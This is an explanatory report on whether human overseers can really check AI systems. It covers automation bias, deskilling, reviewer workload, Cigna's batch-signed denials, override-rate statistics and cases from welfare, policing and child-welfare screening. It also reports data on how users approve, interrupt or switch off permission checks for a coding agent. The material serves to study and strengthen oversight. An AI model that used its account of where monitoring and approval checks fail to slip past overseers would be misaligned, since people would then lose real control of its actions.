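A deployer may know too little about a system it bought to write a test for the people who oversee it. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The figures add up to more than 100%, so some firms must have given both answers.

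This lack of knowledge matters more as firms buy more of their important systems. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. About a third of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them.

Staff can learn when a system fails without knowing how it works inside. A bank can run a bought-in credit model on thousands of its own past loans and find out which customers it misjudges, without seeing the code. A supplier's assurance is a poor substitute for this, since the supplier may have tested the model on other banks' customers. The survey figures are self-reported, so a bank that reports deep knowledge of a bought-in model may have tested it thoroughly, or it may only have read the supplier's documentation.

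It is hard to tell whether firms' understanding has improved. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used. That measure differs from deep knowledge of third-party systems, and the regulators caution against comparing their surveys directly because the respondents and scope have changed.

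The 2026 survey also covered how much firms let AI agents do. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Among those 105, DIGIT reports the following shares:

- 80% used agents to support human decisions
- 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions
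- 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. This caution limits the damage an agent can do before anyone notices, but overseers still need to know just as much, because a person who approves an agent's proposal has to be able to recognize a bad one. Firms also seem to have written more rules than they have put into practice. While 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share carried out periodic reviews.

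### Training and automation bias

Training staff to fill gaps in their knowledge does not always stop them from following wrong advice. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7).

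The trial shows that bad AI advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may arise because the second group did not receive good advice on three cases, rather than because the bad advice misled them. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient or ask for another test.

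Evidence that training helps is thinner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation study from 2026, mentions recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. But that benefit could come from asking better questions or accepting more of the good advice, neither of which would make doctors better at rejecting bad advice. To find out whether training helps with that, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong outputs. A large hospital could run a modest version by training half of its radiologists first and testing everyone before it trains the rest.

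Doctors may also be less suggestible in ordinary practice than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomized trial in real clinics, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether they had had help from the chatbot. The researchers did little better than chance, which they regard as compelling evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result is weaker evidence about whether physicians adopted the chatbot's errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed.

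### Losing the skill to work without AI

Even an overseer who starts out competent may become less so. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centers in Poland where experienced doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. After the AI was introduced, the doctors used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

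One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI to point out growths and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, they had lost some of the subject knowledge they needed to oversee it. But the study was observational. The researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but the patients may still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the centers performed 1,382 examinations, counting those with and without AI, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether a real loss would continue, level off or disappear.

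A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last rates. The six experienced doctors had rates of 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the same three periods.

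The Norwegian trial makes a large loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of roughly five percentage points after using the AI, close to the fall in Poland. These doctors had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, one only 14. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that never used AI, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss.

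### Retesting with the AI switched off

The two colonoscopy studies leave the size of the risk uncertain, but a hospital can retest its own staff without waiting for more research. It needs to test them with the AI switched off, to see whether they still have the skill, and with it switched on, ideally with known AI errors among the cases, to see whether they apply that skill when the AI is wrong. The second test is needed because the doctors in Dratsch's experiment could read mammograms well but still followed the AI's wrong suggestions.

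There is no established interval for retesting overseers. Retesting makes sense after a new software version, which can make their knowledge of the tool's weak spots out of date. It also makes sense after a long absence or a change in how much the department relies on the tool.

Routine results are a poor way to retest one person. Suppose a doctor finds polyps in about 30% of patients and does 100 colonoscopies in each of two periods. Chance alone could make the two rates differ by as much as 13 percentage points, so a real drop of six points would be easy to miss. Individual doctors' rates did vary this much in the Norwegian trial. One experienced doctor's rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7% between the first and last phases, while another's fell from 36.1% to 28.5%. For scans, a hospital can avoid much of this noise by testing everyone on the same stored scans with confirmed diagnoses. This is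 harder for colonoscopy, where finding a polyp also depends on how the doctor handles the instrument.

Switching the AI off for real patients can also harm them, if it helps doctors find abnormalities. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in noticeably more patients while they had it. A radiology department can avoid this harm by having doctors record their own reading before they see the tool's output. The patient still benefits from the tool, and the hospital collects a regular record of how well each doctor reads unaided. However, each scan takes longer to read, and a doctor covering the night alone may not have time for that.

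## Whether overseers have the time and authority to intervene

Even competent overseers can do little about cases they don't have time to read. To check whether its overseers have enough time, a deployer needs only the number of cases that arrive each day, the minutes a proper review takes, and the hours the reviewers have.

### The workload calculation

Suppose a bank's scoring tool recommends a decision on 600 loan applications a day, and a loan officer needs six minutes to check one properly. The bank then needs 60 hours of review every day. Its four loan officers each have six productive hours after meetings, breaks and phone calls, or 24 hours in total. If they divide their time equally among the applications, each application gets 2.4 minutes. If they spend six minutes on each one they check, they check 240 applications, or 40%, and the other 360 get no review.

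The tool can score 1,200 applications as easily as 600, so the number of cases can double without anyone at the bank reconsidering the staff schedule.

| | 600 cases a day | 1,200 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review hours needed | 60 | 120 |
| Review hours available | 24 | 24 |
| Minutes per case, shared equally | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of cases that get six minutes | 40% | 20% |
| Officers needed to check every case | 10 | 20 |

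A bank that can check only some applications has to choose which ones. Checking a random 40% gives it an unbiased estimate of how often the tool is wrong, but leaves most customers unprotected. The bank may catch more errors if it checks the applications where the tool's confidence was lowest, but it will miss the errors the tool makes with high confidence.

The six-minute review time is the easiest number to get wrong, because the bank chooses it. If the bank assumed two minutes, it would need only 20 hours and would appear to have staff to spare. It also has a motive to assume a short time, since every minute of review reduces the savings it expected from the tool. The bank can get a more reliable figure by giving officers a sample of real applications, with no queue waiting, and timing how long they take to read the documents and be able to explain why they agree or disagree with the tool.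 It should also do the calculation for its busiest days, because four officers who cope with an average Wednesday may fall far behind on a Monday.

### What review times can show

The calculation gives the time overseers have for each case, and system logs can show how much of it they use. Case-handling software usually records when a user opens a case and when they submit a decision, and the difference is the review time. An assessor should look at the spread of times as well as the average, because an average of two minutes can come from an officer who spends two minutes on every case or from one who spends 20 minutes on every tenth case and almost none on the others.

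Short review times are a warning sign, but the reviewer may still have been careful. A radiologist may study the images in one program and open the AI tool's report in another only to sign it. A loan officer may have read the file the day before, or the case may be easy. Long review times don't prove that the reviewer was careful, because the recorded time can include a lunch break.

Records of which documents an overseer opened can help show whether they checked them. If a loan officer approved a loan in ten seconds and never opened the applicant's bank statements in any program, the officer did not check the statements.

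### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to those records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former doctor recalled that signing 50 took about ten seconds. PxDx is much simpler than most AI tools, but the doctors had the same role as other overseers because their signature was the last step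 before the computer's output affected a patient.

Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each. According to the records, one doctor also denied 121,000 claims in two months. Working on nothing else for six hours a day over 40 working days, that doctor could have spent about seven seconds on each claim. This estimate is based only on the number of cases and working days, so it avoids the problems with time logs.

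Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop the system, told ProPublica that manually reviewing each rejection would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna had previously found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to review the claims. PxDx let it deny such claims at little cost, partly because doctors did not open the files.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. That July, Cigna (2023) defended PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors. On its page about the process, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and uses no algorithms or AI. The patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code or appeal the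 denial.

The 94% figure describes claims that were paid, so it doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about what doctors did with the rest. Appeals are also a weak safeguard if few people use them, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test and lost an internal review. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been medically necessary.

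### What the courts have decided

Patients sued Cigna. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) called the ProPublica article misleading and argued that PxDx only checks whether a plan covers a treatment. The plaintiffs replied that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found that Cigna could not read this promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

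Drozd also let a claim proceed under a California law that reserves denials on medical grounds for licensed professionals. He reasoned that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, as the plaintiffs alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm. This is an unusually direct judicial statement that review can be too short to count as oversight, but at that stage of the case Drozd had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

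The plaintiffs lost on other points. Three of the six could not pursue their claims about PxDx because Cigna presented evidence that it had not used the system on them, and they had none to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed all six claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients in other lawsuits also struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claims when insurers deny it.

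In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that in March 2027 they finish arguing over whether the case could proceed as a class action, and the court had set a trial for November 2027. The court had not yet decided whether the reviews took place as alleged or broke the law.

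### Formal and practical authority

An overseer has *formal authority* if the rules allow her to overrule the AI system. Her *practical authority* depends on how much effort that takes and what she stands to lose by doing it. A sentence in a job description can satisfy, on paper, the law's requirement that overseers have "authority" without addressing either of these. Gaube and colleagues list effort, economic cost and damage to reputation among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible.

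Some of the time oversight takes goes to paperwork. Suppose the bank's loan officers can accept the tool's recommendation with one click but must spend four minutes writing a justification to reject it. Each officer handles 150 applications a day. If 15 of them need an override, the justifications take an hour, and the time left for reading falls from 2.4 minutes per application to two. An officer who is behind can save four minutes by accepting a recommendation instead of overriding it.

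Written reasons for overrides still help senior staff find patterns in the tool's errors, and having to explain a decision can discourage careless overrides. The bank can keep these benefits and reduce the imbalance between overrides and acceptances by letting officers pick from a short list of reasons when they override the tool, and by asking them to justify a random sample of acceptances.

Productivity targets add pressure to agree with the AI. Gaube and colleagues warn about targets that reward accepting its outputs quickly over engaging with them critically. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A scorecard is not necessarily a target, and Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. But even without a bonus for denials, a doctor whose speed is recorded has a reason not to open files.

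A deployer may also require a supervisor to approve each override. This can prevent bad overrides, but at the district hospital the night doctor would have to wake a senior colleague to reject the scan tool's output, while he could accept it alone. The EU's rule on biometric identification, described earlier, instead makes accepting the output harder by requiring two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That makes sense where a false match could lead police to the wrong person. A deployer should require extra approval for whichever decision would do more harm if it were wrong.

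Finally, an overseer may fear blame. If she overrides the tool and is wrong, she can't point to the tool as she could if she had followed it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, because they judged from their instruments that the reactor had too much water, but it was actually losing water through a valve that had stuck open. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators had the authority to intervene and used it, and much of the early blame fell on them even though their information was misleading.

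### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents like this one and the press coverage that followed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argued that people can wrongly hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system over which that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison (quoted by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers), the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, by accident or by design, and so protects the technological system.

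In his Observer column *Moral crumple zones*, John Naughton applies the term to the Three Mile Island operators, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

Naming an overseer can therefore make a deployer's oversight look stronger while mainly deciding who will take the blame. If the bank gives an officer 2.4 minutes for a six-minute check and puts her name on every loan, she will be blamed for errors she had no time to find, while the managers who chose the staffing level may not be held responsible for anything.

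The usual reply is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. The research described earlier gives this some support. Laux and Ruschemeier list a lack of accountability among the known causes of automation bias, and Gaube and colleagues treat perceived responsibility as part of an overseer's willingness to act. Their hiring example also led them to call for clearer roles where two overseers share a duty, which would be harder to achieve without naming the overseers.

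The reply works only where the overseer can act on the extra care. The Uber driver had a brake pedal and had been looking at a phone, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible even if the company had also made mistakes. Being more careful won't give the loan officer another 3.6 minutes. To keep the benefit of named responsibility without turning overseers into crumple zones, a deployer can also name the manager who sets the workload and give overseers a way to report that they can't do the job in the time available.

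### How an assessor could collect evidence

An assessor can start with a random sample of each overseer's cases, including some from night shifts and the busiest days. For each case, the assessor records the review time and which documents the overseer opened, then compares the time with how long a careful review took in the timing exercise. Comparing busy days with quiet ones is especially useful, because if the time per case halves whenever the number of cases doubles, overseers are probably reading less carefully to keep up with the queue.

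Next, the assessor sits at an overseer's workstation and processes the same case twice in a training copy of the software, first accepting the AI output and then overriding it. The assessor counts the clicks, compulsory text fields, seconds and approvals needed each time. The difference shows how much extra time and work an override takes, though even a large difference does not prove that overseers avoid overrides. The deployer can often reduce the extra work by changing a form.

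Logs and forms do not show what happens to overseers after they disagree with the tool, so the assessor also needs to interview them without their managers present. The interviews should be confidential because staff may fear for their jobs. Two former Cigna doctors who spoke to ProPublica withheld their names for fear of breaking confidentiality agreements. Questions about particular events are likely to produce better evidence than general ones. For example, an assessor could ask an overseer about the last time she disagreed with the tool, including how long the disagreement took to record and whether anyone questioned her about it.

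Interviews can also be unreliable, since people forget and some have grievances. The assessor should interview several overseers separately and check their accounts against the logs and the scorecards that managers use. If three officers describe a speed target that appears in no policy, their monthly appraisals may show whether it exists.

### When AI agents ask for approval

AI agents make the workload harder to predict, because one task can produce many requests for approval. If an employee supervises ten agents and each asks for permission every five minutes, the employee receives 120 requests an hour. That leaves 30 seconds for each, if the employee does nothing else. If a proper check takes two minutes, each hour's requests take four hours to review, so the deployer needs four people.

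Each request may also take longer to check than a single loan application. The employee has to know what the agent has already done, because a harmless-looking step can be the last part of a bad plan. She also has to review this history again every time she switches between agents. The agent waits while she checks, so a careful check visibly delays the work. An "approve all" button would relieve the pressure, but it would also recreate the batch signatures that former Cigna doctors described.

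A better way to reduce the load is to require fewer approvals. A bank could let its agents read files and draft letters without approval but require it before they move money or change a customer's record. If each of the ten agents then asked once an hour, the employee would have six minutes for each request. Nobody would check the steps in between as they happened, so the bank would have to limit the agents' access in advance and make sure it could reverse what they did.

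## What override rates can and cannot show

The software that records how long an overseer spent on a case usually also records whether she changed the AI output. The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that overseers changed. It is easy to calculate, but a low rate can mean either that overseers approve everything without looking or that the AI system is nearly always right.

### Two banks with the same rate

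The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The *catch rate*, h, is the share of wrong outputs that overseers override. The *false-override rate*, f, is the share of correct outputs that they override.

Suppose two banks use a tool that answers yes or no to each loan application and is wrong 5% of the time. Officers at bank A override 80% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones. Officers at bank B override 5% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, as they would if they picked applications at random. Each bank handles 10,000 applications, so each gets 500 wrong answers.

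| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden | 400 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Correct answers overridden | 95 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Override rate | 4.95% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 195 (1.95%) | 950 (9.5%) |

The bottom row is based on the assumption that overriding a wrong answer corrects it and overriding a correct one creates an error. The two banks have almost identical override rates, but Bank A's officers remove more than half of the tool's errors, while Bank B's officers nearly double them.

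Under the same assumption, overseers reduce errors only if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × f, so more than half of their overrides must be justified. The catch rate must be more than 19 times the false-override rate if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times if the tool is wrong 1% of the time, so a very accurate tool is hard to improve on. A bank can check whether it meets this condition by having a senior officer re-examine a random sample of overrides. About 81% would be justified at bank A, and 5% at bank B.

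*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, has a measure for what separates the two banks. It is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For bank A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33, so d′ is about 3.2. For bank B, the two values are equal, so d′ is 0, which means the officers can't tell wrong answers from correct ones at all.

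A high d′ does not guarantee a good result, because overseers with the same ability can differ in how readily they override. Suppose bank A's officers become more suspicious and start overriding 5% of correct answers, with d′ unchanged. Their catch rate rises to about 94%, but 5.1% of the bank's final decisions are wrong, slightly more than with the tool alone. Whether the extra overrides are worthwhile depends on the work. A hospital might accept many unnecessary second readings to avoid missing one brain bleed, but a bank gains little from catching more errors if it wrongly refuses hundreds of good customers.

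The override rate is more informative when the deployer knows how often the tool is wrong. Overseers can't have caught more errors than the outputs they changed, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If a local evaluation shows that a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and staff override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. Changes in the override rate can also be informative. If a software update doubled the tool's error rate to 10%, bank A's override rate would rise to 8.9%, while bank B's would stay at 5%.

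### Low rates in Poland, Catalonia and Spain

Polish job centres used a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which decided what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites labour ministry figures from 2015 showing that staff had changed only 0.58% of the profiles. But 49.3% of the counsellors had changed at least one, so many of them knew how to do it.

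Some of the reluctance came from the effort and risk of disagreeing. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by a researcher who studied the system, adds that staff lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The low override rate is therefore weak evidence that counsellors agreed with the tool.

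But the figure may also understate how much influence the counsellors had. They entered the answers to 16 of the tool's 24 questions, fitting what unemployed people told them into fixed lists that those people never saw. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if someone's only problem was having no address. Some staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the lowest profile regardless of the scoring. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could choose different answers, and the system would record no override.

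To work out a catch rate for the Polish tool, someone would first have had to decide which profile was right for each person, and "employment potential" has no obvious test. The country's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it, holding that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it could use. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020) dates the tool's use from 2014 to 2019.

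Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Psychologists, social workers and others enter the information, and about a hundred staff called validators decide whether the resulting risk level is right. Eleven years after the tool was introduced, a Catalan official said that the validators and the tool agreed "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. By that estimate, the validators changed at most 5% of results.

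In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested the current RisCanvi model on 1,881 people released in 2019. It made the wrong prediction for 28.5% of them and missed 84.3% of those who reoffended. If validators changed 5% of such predictions, they could correct at most about 18% of the wrong ones.

That would be a poor catch rate for a radiologist, because a bleed is already on the scan and a careful reader can find it. But a validator can't know whether a prisoner will reoffend, and someone with a one-in-five chance of reoffending may do so even though the score was reasonable. The two percentages also cover different things, since the official was speaking of all RisCanvi results and the test covered only reoffending after release.

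Many of RisCanvi's misses also result from a choice to limit false alarms. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, found that the tool's thresholds kept false alarms down but produced many misses. It counted a reoffender as missed if the tool had rated the person medium or low risk, but a validator who accepts a "medium" rating may still take the risk seriously. The audit's error rates describe only the algorithm, not the procedures staff follow afterwards, so they can't show whether the validators improve on the algorithm.

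The audit also found that the statistical weights and thresholds from 2017 had never been updated, and recommended a new model and an accuracy report at least every six months. The Catalan justice department planned a recalibration for 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Singh and Castillo describe the system as still operating in 2026. Ara also reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. No override rate would reveal this gap, because these prisoners had no current score for anyone to override.

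Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, although they could raise the score by hand. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. Officials also gave it in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, which carries a New York Times investigation. Officers may have kept the automatic result just as often ten years later, or the later accounts may repeat the earlier number.

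The Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had scored as negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but the review includes only women who were killed. If most women who report violence receive low scores, many victims will have had low scores even if the tool ranks risk fairly well. Interior ministry figures instead group women by the score they received. About 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible later reported being harmed again. Judging the officers would require knowing how often they raised the score for women who were later harmed and how often for women who were not, but the 95% figure combines the two groups.

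Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials who use VioGén and RisCanvi have set aside their own judgment because of automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious. He also argues that the human oversight required by the EU AI Act is ineffective in practice. The override rates are consistent with this view, and the Polish case shows that administrative pressure can discourage overrides. But his study draws on laws, technical evaluations and institutional documents, so it doesn't establish how well individual officers tell good scores from bad ones.

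### High rates for drug-safety alerts

Doctors provide the opposite example. When they prescribe a drug on a computer, software may warn them about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a dose that is too high. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI, but doctors face the same choice to accept or override them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

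A rate that high could mean that doctors ignore warnings, or that the software warns them about things that don't matter. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found both in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors in their study overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about patients with kidney problems. As with banks A and B, the override rates were nearly the same but the results were very different, because the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

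Hospitals still use such alerts, and the two findings call for different remedies. A hospital should make its allergy alerts more selective, since most of them were not useful, and find out why doctors dismiss the kidney warnings, since most of those deserved attention. If it looked only at the overall override rate, it might switch off both kinds of alert.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

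To compare overrides of wrong and correct outputs, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. A deployer can plant known errors among its cases for this purpose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced errors that could be identified.

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marks certain high-risk cases as "mandatory", and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros instead of the real numbers, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs the correct scores and compares them with what the workers did.

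Workers sent 66% of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, but only 57% of those that the tool had labeled by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels, which means less than 34% of the correct ones. This gives a d′ of at least 0.24, which is better than chance but far below bank A's 3.2. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because overriding a correct label was not necessarily a mistake. The county expected them to weigh the score against other facts, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

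They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

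To explain why they did so well, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had heard the call and could still open the original records, where the missing numbers were correct. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. They may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. Someone who judges each case from the records will disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one, even if she believes the tool is working perfectly. Her independent judgment still protects the child, but she might not report the fault.

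The study is the best evidence in this section that overseers can correct an AI system in real work, but the errors it covers were unusually easy to catch because the correct information was one screen away. If the model had given too little weight to some danger, the records might not have revealed it. Most of the displayed scores were also right or nearly right. Workers hired since 2016 have always worked with a score, so they may have had less practice at judging the records without one.

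### Approving and interrupting AI agents

A person who oversees an AI agent can refuse a step before the agent takes it, interrupt the agent while it works, or undo the result afterwards. If a deployer counts only refusals, it may conclude that she has stopped paying attention when she has only switched to interrupting the agent or undoing its work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default at the time, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could let it proceed without asking. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so for the whole session about 20% of the time. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more. New users did so in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is one stretch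 of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

These trends are compatible. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, one of them bad. A user who checks every step approves 19 and refuses one, so she never needs to interrupt. If she turns off permission requests, she approves none and has to interrupt the agent to stop the bad step. She objects once in both cases, although she approves fewer steps and interrupts more often in the second.

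Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, but acknowledges that they may be giving it harder tasks, which need more correction. People who were unhappy with the agent may have given up long before 750 sessions, leaving a group that trusts it more on average. Not every interruption catches an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32%, stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had enough help to continue by themselves in 7%.

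Fewer interventions can also mean the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the formula, p probably fell, so equally careful overseers would have had less to correct.

In more recent figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Anthropic infers that many users approve requests by reflex. This is plausible, but most requests concern routine commands, and a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that replaces most of the requests.

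Its stronger evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Calculating a d′ from that catch rate and the 3% of requests that ordinary users refuse would be a mistake, because the two numbers come from different people doing different work.

The 97% also excludes every action the agent no longer had to ask about. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A company whose programmers now use the automated check can't compare their approval rate with last year's, because the programmers no longer see the same requests.

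### What to record beside each override

A deployer can learn much more from its overrides if it stores the AI output, the final decision and the software version, along with the four items in this table.

| Record | What it can reveal | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Whether the output was wrong or the overseer had another ground, such as a patient's wishes | Busy staff may pick the first reason on the list |
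| Later outcome | Whether the override was justified | The decision can change or hide the outcome |
| Reviewer | Who overrides almost nothing, or far more than colleagues | Colleagues may handle different cases |
| Case type | Where the AI or the overseers do badly | Rare types produce too few cases to judge |

Outcomes are the most valuable evidence of whether an override was right, and the hardest to collect. If a loan officer overrides the tool and refuses an applicant, the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid. If a police officer raises a woman's risk score and she comes to no harm, the new score may have been too high, or the protection she received because of it may have worked. In such cases the deployer has to ask experienced staff to decide the case again, without telling them what the tool recommended or what the overseer did.

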